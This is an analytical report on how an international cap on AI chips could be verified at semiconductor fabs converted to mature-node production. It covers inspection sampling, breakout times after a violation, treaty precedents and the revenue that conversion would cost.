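Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. A full annual inventory at a large plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks and generally requires a shutdown, according to an IAEA description that Baker cites. Such an inventory would be very disruptive at a fab. If each wafer spends two months in production, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month contains about 40,000 of them, in 1,600 carriers that are constantly moving. Baker's cost estimates assume that inspectors can check a fab's output without interrupting production, and he warns that costs could otherwise be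 much higher.

Baker proposes fitting the machines or their power supplies with instruments that monitor production. Suppose the 20,000-wafer fab from the earlier calculation keeps three immersion scanners. It needs 300,000 immersion passes a month for its 28-nanometre wafers, but the scanners can perform about 450,000. If a 7-nanometre wafer takes 40 immersion passes, as SMIC's process appears to, the fab could use the spare capacity to make 3,750 of them a month. Inspectors with a counter on each scanner would notice the extra 150,000 passes immediately. But 200 secret wafers a month would add only 8,000 passes, less than 3% of the permitted total, and the owner could attribute those to rework, in which a fab strips and re-exposes a badly printed layer.

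The owner could also falsify its records before an inspection. To prevent this at nuclear plants, the IAEA uses "mailbox declarations", which operators submit as they work and cannot change later. A fab could report its wafer starts each day in the same way, and inspectors arriving at short notice could compare the reports with the wafer carriers on the floor.

Patel and colleagues write that equipment makers might provide an independent record, because all advanced machines send them some operating data. They add, however, that Chinese law forbids American companies to share such data from China with foreign parties, so a treaty would need an exemption.

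Complete production records would reveal the fab's yields, its costs and the size of each customer's orders. A counter that transmitted only a monthly total would reveal much less, but inspectors would learn only that a machine had been used more than expected, not which wafers it had processed.

### Samples under an electron microscope

A technician can cut through a finished chip and examine the exposed edge with a scanning electron microscope, which can resolve features a few nanometres wide. They can easily see whether the transistors are flat or have fins. They can also measure the distance between gates, which is more than twice as large at 28 nanometres as at 5.

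Cutting destroys the chip, and *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) notes that electron microscopy is impractical for every device anyway. Inspectors would have to take random samples. If a share f of the wafers is undeclared, the probability that n samples include at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Each sample misses the undeclared wafers with probability 1 − f, so all n samples miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. With f = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of detection is about 95%. The table applies the formula to a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month and assumes six accelerators per wafer, the rate calculated earlier for Nvidia's Rubin. A secret 7-nanometre line might produce more or fewer per wafer.

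| Undeclared share | Undeclared wafers a month | Accelerators a month | Samples for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 6,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 200 | 1,200 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 600 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 120 | 2,995 |

An owner who makes only a few undeclared wafers a month is less likely to be caught in any one month, but the overall chance of detection grows with each wafer. If the fab makes N wafers a month and inspectors sample n of them, that chance reaches 95% after about 3N/n undeclared wafers, however slowly the owner makes them. With 300 samples a month from 20,000 wafers, that is 200 wafers, or about 1,200 accelerators. This is well above the 16 H100-class chips at which the MIRI draft requires monitoring, but far fewer than the 100,000 or more in the clusters that AI companies use.

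The formula assumes that inspectors sample from all the wafers in the fab. If they choose from the owner's list of declared wafers, f is zero in that group, and they will find nothing however many samples they take. So they would have to pick carriers directly from the overhead track, the storage racks, the machines' loading ports and the scrap bins, using random numbers the owner could not predict.

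The samples also have to be independent. An owner would probably make a secret product in whole lots of 25 wafers. If inspectors took all 300 wafers from 12 lots, they would in effect have only 12 samples, and their chance of detecting a violation involving 1% of production would fall to about 11%. Taking one wafer from each of 300 lots avoids this problem. Some wafers carry several designs, so inspectors should also examine more than one part of each wafer.

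An advanced wafer takes about three months to make. If inspectors examined only finished wafers, an owner who cheated on 1% of them could have 600 more illicit wafers in production by the time the first one came out. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking samples partway through production. After the fab has formed the gates and before wiring covers them, an electron microscope can measure them from above without destroying the wafer. But a check at that stage would not show what happens to the wafer afterwards. The IRIS paper calls this the gap between "time of check" and "time of use", and inspectors could narrow it by sealing each wafer carrier after sampling from it.

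Examining finished chips would expose fewer secrets than examining masks. TechInsights and similar firms already buy chips, cut them up and sell the measurements, and competitors already know most of what these firms find in a 28-nanometre process. Customers would worry more about inspectors examining unreleased products. Inspectors could look only at the transistors and return the remains, but then they would not know whether the circuits were designed for AI.

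### Materials and power

Baker suggests monitoring fabs' purchases, because every undeclared wafer starts as a blank that someone had to buy. Blank wafers are the easiest material to count. The main complication is that fabs also use many test wafers, which they polish and reuse, so an owner could divert some of them to secret production.

Other materials are less informative. Scher and Thiergart doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. The clearest exceptions at a converted fab would be the special light-sensitive coatings that an EUV scanner needs and the tin droplets it hits with a laser to produce light. A 7-nanometre wafer made without EUV would use nearly twice as many coats of ordinary light-sensitive material as a 28-nanometre one. But if only 1% of the wafers were secret, total consumption would rise by less than 2%, which normal monthly variation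 could hide.

Total electricity use has the same limitation, because a small secret line would hardly change it in a working fab. Meters on individual circuits would be more useful, since an EUV scanner draws enough extra power compared with an immersion scanner for inspectors to detect when an EUV scanner is running. Detailed consumption data would help a competitor estimate the owner's costs and perhaps some of its recipes, although suppliers and the power company already have some of this data.

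### From the fab to the packaging plant

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed American and Soviet inspectors to watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Wafers are much easier to smuggle than missiles. At six accelerators per wafer, one box of 25 wafers would be enough for 150 accelerators, and Scher and colleagues warn that it is difficult to tell what a chip does from its appearance. Inspectors would have to seal and number each box at the fab and match it with a receipt at the packaging plant.

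The packaging plant is also a good place to look for AI chips, because accelerators are usually packaged with high-bandwidth memory. Only three companies make this memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Chips for window controllers and door sensors don't need it, so any order that combined it with a converted fab's wafers would stand out. The check would miss AI chips that use ordinary memory, including the car processors discussed earlier.

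Tracking can also fail when the declared customer is a front. Huawei, which US export controls barred from placing such orders, obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms, according to Patel and colleagues. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* tightened US rules for foundries and packaging companies.

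Under these rules, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or finer, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists three ways to overcome the presumption. Broadly, the foundry can show that an approved company designed the chip, or a trusted foundry or packaging company can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

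A treaty could use the same presumption for every wafer that leaves a converted fab without a complete record. The transistor limit would not help, because Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre graphics processor had only 8 billion transistors. American officials rely heavily on what companies tell them, but treaty inspectors would need to visit the packaging plants. The fab's owner would have to disclose its customers and how much they buy, which chip companies guard closely.

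### What counts as a violation

Inspectors can measure a wafer accurately and still disagree about whether it is legal. An agreement could set the limit by node, transistor type, performance or end use, all of which US law has used.

| US rule | What it covers | Status of a planar 22 nm chip |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules on "advanced-node" chips | Logic at 16/14 nm or finer, or with non-planar transistors | Not advanced |
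| CHIPS Act guardrails on "legacy" chips | Logic at 28 nm or coarser, with planar transistors and no advanced 3D packaging | Not legacy |
| Export rules on AI chips | Chips above a set processing performance, with some exemptions for chips not meant for data centres | Depends on performance |

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises chip factories in the United States, and its guardrails limit how far recipients may expand in China and a few other countries. Planar processes at around 20 to 22 nanometres are neither "legacy" under the Act nor "advanced" under the export rules. Foundries use 22 nanometres for the kind of IoT chip a converted fab might make, so a treaty that used the Act's definition for permitted chips and the export rules' definition for forbidden ones would leave an important product neither permitted nor forbidden.

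A node name is a poor test because the manufacturer chooses it. Patel and his co-authors cite the Chinese memory maker CXMT, whose memory chips fell under the US controls of 2022. When officials changed the method of calculating the relevant dimension in 2023, the same process fell just outside the controls. CXMT also renamed the node, from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19. In December 2024 the United States switched its test to memory cell area and chip density, which a laboratory can measure. A treaty could likewise specify a minimum distance between gates.

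The rule on transistor type is the easiest to enforce. Fins are visible in a single cross-section, and a fab limited to planar processes has no legitimate reason to make any, so one confirmed sample would establish a violation.

**Performance.** The US measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The main threshold is 4,800, and Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000. Google's 28-nanometre accelerator of 2015 scores 736, so a converted fab could make any number of them without exceeding the US limit. To exclude such chips, a treaty would need a much lower limit, and inspectors would have to examine designs or test finished chips.

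**End use.** Inspectors in a fab cannot see where its chips will be used. The CHIPS Act guardrails include an end-use test, which lets a subsidised company build a new legacy fab in China if at least 85% of the fab's output goes into products used there. Officials would have to follow the chips through many other companies to check that figure.

The guardrails also show that a definition of expansion can fail to cover conversion. The US Commerce Department tied capacity expansion to added clean-room space so that companies could keep upgrading their machines. If a treaty used the same measure, the owner of a converted fab could install advanced equipment in the existing clean room without breaking the limit.

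### Validated end users

The United States has also tried to control what foreign-owned fabs in China do by attaching conditions to their equipment. A company with "validated end-user" status could receive specified American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. To qualify, it needed a history of civilian work and had to keep the goods at approved sites, use them only for approved purposes, maintain records and accept reviews by American officials. In 2023 the United States gave Samsung and SK Hynix broad approvals for their Chinese memory fabs but excluded EUV machines.

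The scheme had some of the features a converted fab would need, including named sites, a list of permitted equipment and a right of access. Its conditions covered equipment and did not require routine sampling of wafers. The United States granted the status and could withdraw it. It removed three entities in December 2024 (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). In August 2025 it announced that the approvals for Samsung and SK Hynix would end that December. Officials intended to license the equipment these fabs needed to keep running, but not equipment for expansion or upgrades.

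A government that controls a fab's spare parts and upgrades has strong influence over the fab, even without an inspector in the building. But a converted fab's owner would want assurance that nobody could cut off its supplies over an unrelated dispute.

### A conversion that the other side did not accept

New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, shows that a conversion can remain in dispute even with inspections. The treaty limited each side to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not, and allowed them to convert surplus ones instead of destroying them. The United States converted 56 submarine missile tubes, four on each of 14 boats, and 41 B-52H bombers, and stopped counting them toward the limit.

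When the limits took effect in February 2018, the United States declared exactly 800. Russia's foreign ministry objected that it could not confirm that the converted tubes were unable to launch missiles or the bombers unable to carry nuclear weapons. It also objected that the United States had excluded four missile silos by classing them as training silos. By Russia's count, the United States was 101 over the limit. American officials replied that they had followed the treaty's conversion procedures and were in full compliance.

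Lack of access was not the main problem. According to Wasil and colleagues, the treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, which could include checks on conversions. Baker classes Russia's complaints under this and two earlier treaties as relatively minor or tenuous. Still, the two governments never settled the question in the treaty's consultative commission, where neither could overrule the other, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

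The same argument could easily arise if the owner of a converted fab left an immersion scanner in place and used a software lock to prevent the precise alignment that 7-nanometre chips need. Inspectors could confirm that the lock was on, but the other parties might reasonably doubt that it would stay on, or that the owner had no key. To avoid this, the parties would have to agree before conversion which parts the owner must remove from each type of machine, and demonstrate on one machine that it no longer worked for advanced chips. The MIRI draft would end monitoring after a repurposing "done satisfactorily", but does not define that phrase.

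## How long a converted fab would take to return to AI chips

If a converted fab kept its advanced machines running, its owner could have new AI accelerators about five months after deciding to break the agreement, or after roughly one to two years if the machines were in storage. No company is known to have converted a 5-nanometre fab to mature-node production, let alone converted it back, so these estimates are based on the schedules of new fabs, the changes chipmakers already make between nodes and the time a wafer takes to get through production.

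### The stages of a return

In the breakout formula, T = r + p + N/q, the restart time r covers reinstalling machines, requalifying the process and recovering yield. The production time p covers wafer processing and packaging.

The best public evidence on how long reinstalling machines would take comes from TSMC's new fabs in Arizona. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said that the second fab's building was complete, that machines would move in during 2026 and that volume production would start in the second half of 2027. That schedule allows between seven and 23 months from move-in to volume production, depending on the exact dates. The first Arizona fab took about two years, from the arrival of its first machines in December 2022 to volume production in the last quarter of 2024.

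Both schedules cover equipping an empty building and getting the whole process to work, but a converted fab would still have most of its machines. In the earlier example of a 20,000-wafer fab, the owner would have to bring back at least four EUV scanners, two immersion scanners and about a third of the etching and deposition machines. An EUV scanner travels in dozens of containers and takes months to reassemble and calibrate, but crews can work on several machines at once. A reasonable range for this work is four to 12 months.

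The owner would have to requalify its 5-nanometre process. It would still have the recipes, but it would have retuned its etching and deposition machines for flat transistors. Engineers would have to restore the old settings and send trial wafers through the whole process, which takes about three months each time, though they could test short sequences of steps sooner. For comparison, TSMC plans to begin trial production of its next process, A14, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Requalifying an old process should take less time than introducing a new one, so one to six months seems plausible. A state in a hurry could skip the 1,000-hour reliability tests and accept that more chips would fail in use.

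**Recovering yield.** Large AI chips suffer most from a dirty or badly tuned line. A common approximation is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A the area of the chip in square centimetres and D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A large accelerator die covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.064 defects per square centimetre, 60% of such dies work. If D rises to 0.2 after a restart, only 20% do, whereas 82% of phone-sized dies of 1 square centimetre would still work. Designers reduce the loss by including spare circuits, so a defect doesn't always ruin an accelerator.

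Low yield would matter to a company that had to sell its chips at a profit, but a government that wanted accelerators quickly could start production at a 20% yield and discard the defective chips. Yield therefore affects monthly output, q, more than it affects r.

**Processing and packaging.** Epoch AI gives about three months for processing in the fab and ten weeks for packaging and shipment. Each lot of wafers spends part of its time in the fab queuing for busy machines. A fab can process a few lots much faster by moving them to the front of every queue, but it can't do this for its whole output.

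| Stage | Likely duration | What can overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstalling machines | None if they stayed, otherwise 4 to 12 months | Engineers can retune the machines still in place |
| Requalifying and recovering yield | 1 to 6 months | Trial wafers that work are also the first product |
| Wafer processing | About 3 months | Nothing, for any one wafer |
| Packaging with HBM | About 10 weeks | The owner can order memory and book packaging on the first day |

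The last two stages must be done in sequence, so p is a little over five months, however well the owner has prepared. p would be shorter only if the owner had secretly kept finished dies or half-processed wafers.

### Four designs for the advanced machines

An agreement could leave the advanced machines running, leave them idle in the building, move them to sealed storage in the same country or send them abroad. For each design, the table shows the sum of p and the estimated r, along with the most similar case in Iran.

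| Design | r | First accelerators after | Nearest case in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left running | Days to 1 month | 5 to 6 months | Spinning cascades at Fordow enriched uranium after four days |
| Idle in place | 1 to 6 months | 6 to 11 months | Iran announced the restart of Fordow's idle cascades a day after the first announcement |
| Stored under seal | 6 to 18 months | 11 to 23 months | Advanced centrifuges, probably from storage, ran at Natanz within about two months |
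| Sent abroad | Indefinite for the original process, 3 to 12 months for a 7 nm process without EUV | 8 to 17 months, with less capable chips | None, because Iran kept its centrifuges |

**Left running.** If the line was still making phone chips or test wafers, the owner would need only a set of masks for an accelerator, which it might already have. The restart itself could be as quick as Fordow's. Unlike at Fordow, the other parties would have five months before the first chips appeared, but to use all of that time they would have to notice the change when the first AI wafers entered the line.

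If the scanners were left idle in place, the owner would need to bring them back to working temperature and vacuum, recalibrate them and restore the recipes on the other machines. In the best case, the first run of wafers works. The six-month upper end of the range allows for two failed runs. Even the longest total, 11 months, is shorter than the 12 months' notice that the MIRI draft requires of a state that lawfully leaves the treaty.

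**Stored under seal.** The owner would have to reinstall the machines before finishing requalification. The lower end of the range assumes the owner had prepared the site and the machines had been well maintained. Optics and vacuum parts deteriorate without care, so the agreement would have to specify who could maintain the stored machines and how often. Frequent maintenance would protect the owner's investment but shorten r.

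If a fab's EUV scanners had been sent abroad and the host country refused to return them, the fab could not go back to its original 5-nanometre process without replacements. Export controls could block those replacements for a long time. The Dutch government, for example, has never let ASML deliver an EUV machine to China.

But TSMC's first 7-nanometre process didn't use EUV either. A fab that lost only its EUV scanners could set up that process, or a similar one, on its immersion scanners. Texas Instruments took about a year to get a known process running at the plant it bought from Micron, which supports the upper end of the range. Sending EUV scanners abroad would therefore reduce the number and quality of AI chips a fab could make after a breach, but might not delay the first ones beyond a year and a half. For a longer delay, the owner would have to give up most of its immersion scanners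 too, which is practical only if the fab makes products that don't need them, such as power switches.

### What the industry's own changes show

TSMC has been converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work throughout 2026. In January Wei said TSMC would do this wherever necessary. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said it was under way in Tainan, and in July he said it was continuing. TSMC has not said how long each machine is out of use, and its sales figures don't show it either. Revenue from 3-nanometre wafers rose by about a third between the first and second quarters, while 5-nanometre revenue rose by about 3%, but new machines, higher prices and better productivity could account for much of that growth.

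TSMC shares machines among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, so when one line is busy, its wafers can go to a machine that normally serves another node. This suggests that many machines can change nodes with little more than a new recipe and some checks. An owner with an advanced fab near the converted one could share machines in the same way to make up for those it had given up.

These moves are much easier than a return from 28 nanometres, which would also require switching from flat transistors back to fins. TSMC's engineers also work on all three advanced nodes every day. TSMC's practice therefore gives only a lower bound on r for a converted fab, but it makes the one-month figure for idle machines credible.

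TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, shows that a fab building isn't closely tied to one node. TSMC first announced the site for processes no finer than 6 nanometres. In January 2026, with construction under way, chief executive C.C. Wei said that customers' needs would determine the technology. By April TSMC had chosen 3 nanometres, with volume production planned for 2028, 21 to 32 months later. That time includes finishing the building and buying the machines. TSMC had no production line there to convert, so Kumamoto is better evidence about how adaptable clean rooms are than about how long reconversion takes. If a treaty permits new mature-node fabs, an owner could similarly switch to a finer node late in construction.

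TSMC also plans to wind down two mature-node fabs, one for 6-inch wafers and one for 8-inch wafers, and use the space to support leading-edge production. The space may be used for packaging or other auxiliary work, since modern machines for 12-inch wafers have different requirements.

SMIC had a harder task than the other companies because it had to reach a new node without EUV and with restricted access to American equipment. It began volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019, and TechInsights identified a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in 2022, so the move took less than three years. An owner that had already made 7-nanometre chips would know the process and could probably return to it faster. SMIC's time is a reasonable upper bound for a capable company that kept its immersion scanners, though a company that had never made fin-shaped transistors might need longer.

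### Staff, suppliers and customers

Restarting an advanced line takes skilled workers as well as machines. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab, blamed a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. Wei said in April that TSMC still puts its newest processes in Taiwan first because the fabs need to work closely with its research staff. A converted fab far from its owner's research centre might therefore take longer to return to AI chips than one beside it.

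How much skill the owner lost would depend on how much advanced production the agreement stopped. If it cut AI chips by half and TSMC went on making phone processors at 3 nanometres, TSMC's engineers would stay in practice and could move to the converted fab within weeks. If all advanced production stopped, people would retire, move to other industries or forget details that nobody had written down. There is no good measure of how fast this happens. An agreement could hardly forbid engineers to stay in practice elsewhere.

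**Suppliers.** An EUV scanner needs regular replacement parts and specialist service from ASML. If the other parties could stop ASML and the main American and Japanese equipment makers from serving a fab, its output would fall as parts wore out. The United States tried something similar in October 2022, when it barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. SMIC went on making 7-nanometre chips, so a fab can survive the loss of service, at least if it doesn't use EUV. Output would also fall more slowly if the owner had stockpiled parts, so an agreement could limit the spares for advanced machines that the owner keeps on site.

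Replacement machines would be hard to buy quickly. Wei said in April that TSMC was trying to bring deliveries forward and that supply was still very tight. Machines might become easier to buy under a limit on AI chips, because fabs would cancel orders and many owners would sell surplus machines. The limit would then weaken this obstacle to resuming AI chip production when the parties most wanted it in place.

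**Customers.** Designing a chip for a new process can take longer than restarting a fab. TSMC's customers now commit at least two to three years ahead, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that changing foundries takes about five years. But an accelerator that the fab had made before conversion would need no new design. An owner that had kept the masks could restart production at once, and one that had kept only the design files could order new masks. An agreement that covered machines but not old accelerator designs would leave open one of the easiest ways to save a year or more.

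The converted fab's customers might also delay a return, since carmakers that lost their supply could sue. The risk of lawsuits should deter a company considering a return to accelerators for profit. It would have much less effect on a government that had decided to break the treaty, since the government could pay compensation or order the fab to switch.

### How many accelerators a returned fab could make

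A wafer is round and chips are rectangular, so some of the area near the edge goes to waste. A standard approximation for the number of dies on a wafer is

n = π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the die's area. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, close to the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure, the first term is about 88 and the second about 24, which leaves 65 dies. At 20,000 wafers a month and 60% yield, the output is

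20,000 × 65 × 0.6 = 780,000 working dies a month.

Each Nvidia H100 uses one such die, so the fab could make enough for 780,000 H100s a month. At full output, it would make the dies for a 100,000-GPU cluster in four days, so N/q adds almost nothing to the breakout time. Even at 20% yield, it would make 260,000 dies a month.

Newer accelerators need more silicon each. Rubin has two large dies, so the same output would be enough for 390,000 Rubins a month. The rate calculated earlier from Chiam and colleagues, about six Rubins per wafer, gives 120,000. Their number may be lower because they also allow for the processors and networking chips in the same servers. Even 120,000 a month is more than a cluster's worth.

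**Packaging limits.** Each H100 uses five stacks of HBM, so 780,000 of them would need 3.9 million stacks a month. In July Wei said that tight packaging capacity at TSMC was limiting its customers' growth. If a treaty also capped packaging and HBM plants, they would determine how many accelerators a state could finish, and the state could have a large stock of dies but few working accelerators. If the treaty left those plants uncapped, a fall in permitted AI production would give them spare capacity that a fab breaking the agreement could use.

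The fab's output would also depend on the equipment it had kept. In the earlier example, three immersion scanners could support 12,900 wafers a month at 5 nanometres if the EUV scanners came back. Without EUV, they could support about 11,250 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, with 40 immersion passes per wafer. The table assumes a 30% yield for that process and chips with a third of the H100's performance, roughly what Huawei's SMIC-made accelerators achieve.

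| What the fab makes after a breach | Wafers a month | Working dies a month | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm, with all its machines back | 20,000 | 780,000 | 780,000 |
| 5 nm, with EUV back but only three immersion scanners | 12,900 | 503,000 | 503,000 |
| 7 nm, without EUV and with three immersion scanners | 11,250 | 219,000 | 73,000 |

Keeping EUV scanners out of the fab would cut its output of computing power by about 90%. This reduction might be a better reason to remove the scanners than the delay in returning to AI chips, although the remaining 73,000 H100 equivalents a month would still be significant.

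### AI chips without reconversion

A converted fab could also make AI chips on its 28-nanometre line without new machines or a change of process, but the chips would perform much worse and use far more electricity.

Chips for running models are the easier case. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, made at 28 nanometres, covered no more than about 330 mm², so around 177 fit on a wafer. At 60% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would produce 2.1 million chips. About 22 of them match one H100 in 8-bit operations, so a month's output would equal 97,000 H100s. That figure overstates the old chip's usefulness, because each one could read only 34 gigabytes a second from its memory. Matching the H100's memory speed would take about 100 chips, which cuts the month's output to 21,000 equivalents. On that measure, the chips would use about ten times as much electricity as the H100s they replaced.

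Training needs more precise arithmetic and faster memory, but both are possible at 28 nanometres. AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a 2015 graphics card, had a 28-nanometre processor and HBM in the same package. It performed 8.6 trillion operations a second, against about 990 trillion 16-bit operations for the H100. Around 115 of these cards would match the H100's rate, but they would draw about 32 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for one H100.

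A modern design made only for AI would do better than a gaming card. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and AMD's chip had 8.9 billion, so matching one H100 would take roughly nine 28-nanometre chips at minimum, and at least three and a half times the power. The converted fab could make about 1.1 million chips of this size a month, equivalent to between 9,500 and 120,000 H100s depending on the design. A month's output would draw about 300 megawatts before cooling, as much as a very large data centre.

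High electricity use would make such a programme expensive and conspicuous, but might not deter a state with no other source of chips. The owner also would not need to wait for r. It would need a chip design, and Google took about 15 months to get its first chip from the start of design into its data centres, but a state could prepare the design while still complying. This strengthens the case for the performance limit proposed earlier.

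### The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for converted plants

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules for converting banned factories to civilian use. Article V normally requires a state to destroy a chemical weapons plant, but the state may ask to convert it "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The member states decide together whether to allow it.

The main test is how easily the plant could be converted back. The state must convert it so that it is "not more capable of being reconverted" than any other plant in peaceful use that doesn't handle the most dangerous listed chemicals, but the state need not make reconversion impossible.

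OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* sets out the detailed rules:

- The state must explain how its plan will prevent a standby capability to make weapons. For a plant not yet in civilian use, it must also justify the request on economic grounds.
- It must destroy all specialised equipment and remove the special features of the buildings.
- It can't begin until it has signed an agreement with OPCW on conditions and inspections for that plant.
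- The converted plant may not make, process or consume the chemicals on the two most restricted lists.
- States that joined at the start had six years to finish.
- For ten years after OPCW certifies the conversion, inspectors can enter at any time, see every area and item of equipment, and take samples. The state also reports each year on what the plant does.
- After ten years, OPCW's Executive Council decides what further checks to make.

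The state also pays for the inspections unless the council decides otherwise.

Under a separate rule in the convention, a plant that a state temporarily converted to destroy its weapons must take at least as long to reactivate as a closed plant under maintenance. Applied to fabs, this rule would prohibit any conversion that left advanced machines running, because those machines could return to making AI chips sooner than idle ones could be restarted.

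No plant converted under the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have gone back to making weapons. According to OPCW (2025), by the end of 2023 its director-general had certified 74 of the 97 declared production plants as destroyed and the other 23 as converted. Five states carried out the 23 conversions, according to a United Nations document. In 2024, inspections of two converted plants in Libya took a total of 25 inspector-days.

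A fab treaty could not expect the same success as the Chemical Weapons Convention. States with chemical weapons had agreed to give them up entirely, and they destroyed their declared stocks under inspection. No company could legally sell nerve agent, so the owner of a converted plant had no commercial reason to resume making it. But AI chips would remain valuable, and a treaty with a cap would still let some companies make them legally. The convention's greatest difficulty has been incomplete declarations. In 2024, more than ten years after Syria joined, the OPCW was still trying to establish whether Syria's original declaration was complete.

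### An equivalent standard for fabs

The convention's rules could be adapted to fabs as follows.

| Rule for a chemical plant | Equivalent for a fab |
|---|---|
| The state asks permission and the members decide | The owner submits a plan, and the treaty body approves the product, process and output before work begins |
| No more capable of reconversion than an ordinary peaceful plant | No more immersion scanners, etching machines or deposition machines than a fab built for the same product and output would have |
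| Destroy specialised equipment | Destroy the EUV scanners or send them abroad, together with their spare parts, and destroy the masks for past accelerators |
| No work with the most restricted chemicals | No fin-shaped transistors, no half-finished wafers from other fabs and no chips above the performance limit |
| Six years to finish | A deadline for each production line, with no advanced wafers in the meantime |
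| Ten years of access at any time, then a review | The same access from the day the treaty body certifies the conversion, with checks continuing unless the parties agree to reduce them |

In the 20,000-wafer example, the second row would require the owner to give up two of its five immersion scanners and about a third of its etching and deposition machines.

Matching an ordinary 28-nanometre fab is not a very demanding test. A converted fab that met it exactly could still follow SMIC's route to 7 nanometres and produce its first AI chips in 8 to 17 months. If the parties wanted the return to take longer, they could permit only products that an ordinary fab makes without immersion scanners. The same test would then require the owner to remove all its immersion scanners.

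The Chemical Weapons Convention can judge converted plants against ordinary chemical industry because the OPCW inspects that industry too. In 2024 it inspected industrial sites 200 times and converted weapons plants twice. If inspectors under a fab treaty visited only converted fabs, a state could easily get around the treaty by upgrading a mature-node fab that had never made advanced chips. The parties would therefore need at least to register the immersion scanners in all fabs and occasionally visit those with enough of them to make 7-nanometre wafers.

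## What conversion would cost and who would accept it

A 5-nanometre fab converted to 28-nanometre chips would earn about a sixth of its former revenue. The limit on AI chips would cause most of that loss, because it would leave the fab short of work even without conversion. Conversion would recover a little of the lost income, and rebuilding the line would cost less than a year of the lost revenue. Chip designers and cloud companies would lose far more than the fabs.

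### Wafer prices

Foundries negotiate prices privately, so the published figures are estimates. For TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, PhoneArena gives $25,000 to $27,000, citing a Taiwanese financial site, while Wccftech gives about $20,000. TSMC's accounts allow a rough check. On its July earnings call, TSMC reported second-quarter 2026 revenue of $40.2 billion and said the 3-nanometre process brought in 30% of wafer revenue, or at most $12.1 billion. TSMC had capacity for 480,000 to 525,000 of these wafers that quarter, so the average price was at most $23,000 to $25,000 if the lines were full. It was probably a little lower, because total revenue also includes packaging and masks. The calculations below use $22,000.

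The same method works for the 5-nanometre process, which brought in 35% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, or at most $11.8 billion, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). Dividing this by Epoch AI's estimate of 576,000 wafers gives at most $20,500 per wafer, and $18,000 is a reasonable figure after allowing for packaging. TSMC does not publish wafer counts by node, so Epoch AI may have derived its estimate from a price, in which case this check is not independent.

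Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated a price of about $2,900 for a 28-nanometre wafer in 2020. The cost of new capacity suggests that $3,000 is still about right. The Chinese foundry Nexchip is spending 35.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) on a line for 55,000 wafers a month at 40 and 28 nanometres, according to TrendForce. Spread over five years of full production, that is about $1,500 a wafer before materials, power and wages.

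Foundries are raising prices for both advanced and mature nodes. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports increases on all nodes from 7 nanometres down. For 2027, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* forecasts a rise of 5% to 10% for advanced wafers, and AnySilicon lists a possible rise of up to about 10% for TSMC's 28-nanometre wafers. If both forecasts are right, advanced wafers will still cost roughly six times as much as 28-nanometre ones.

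### Income lost per converted wafer

The revenue an owner loses for each advanced wafer it gives up is

L = P_a − m × P_m

where P_a is the price of the advanced wafer, P_m the price of a mature-node wafer and m the number of mature-node wafers the line can make in place of each advanced one. With m = 1, the loss is $15,000 for a 5-nanometre wafer and $19,000 for a 3-nanometre one.

Reused machines can raise m. In the earlier example of a 20,000-wafer fab, four extra dry scanners would allow 31,800 mature-node wafers a month, so m would be 1.59. The table's figures scale this to 50,000 advanced wafers a month, on the assumption that a 3-nanometre fab would gain as many wafers as a 5-nanometre one.

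| Line before conversion | Revenue before, a year | After, with m = 1 | After, with m = 1.59 | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $10.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.9 billion | $7.9–9.0 billion |
| 3 nm | $13.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.9 billion | $10.3–11.4 billion |

The extra wafers would recover only about a tenth of the lost revenue, and the owner could make them only by keeping machines that a strict agreement would remove.

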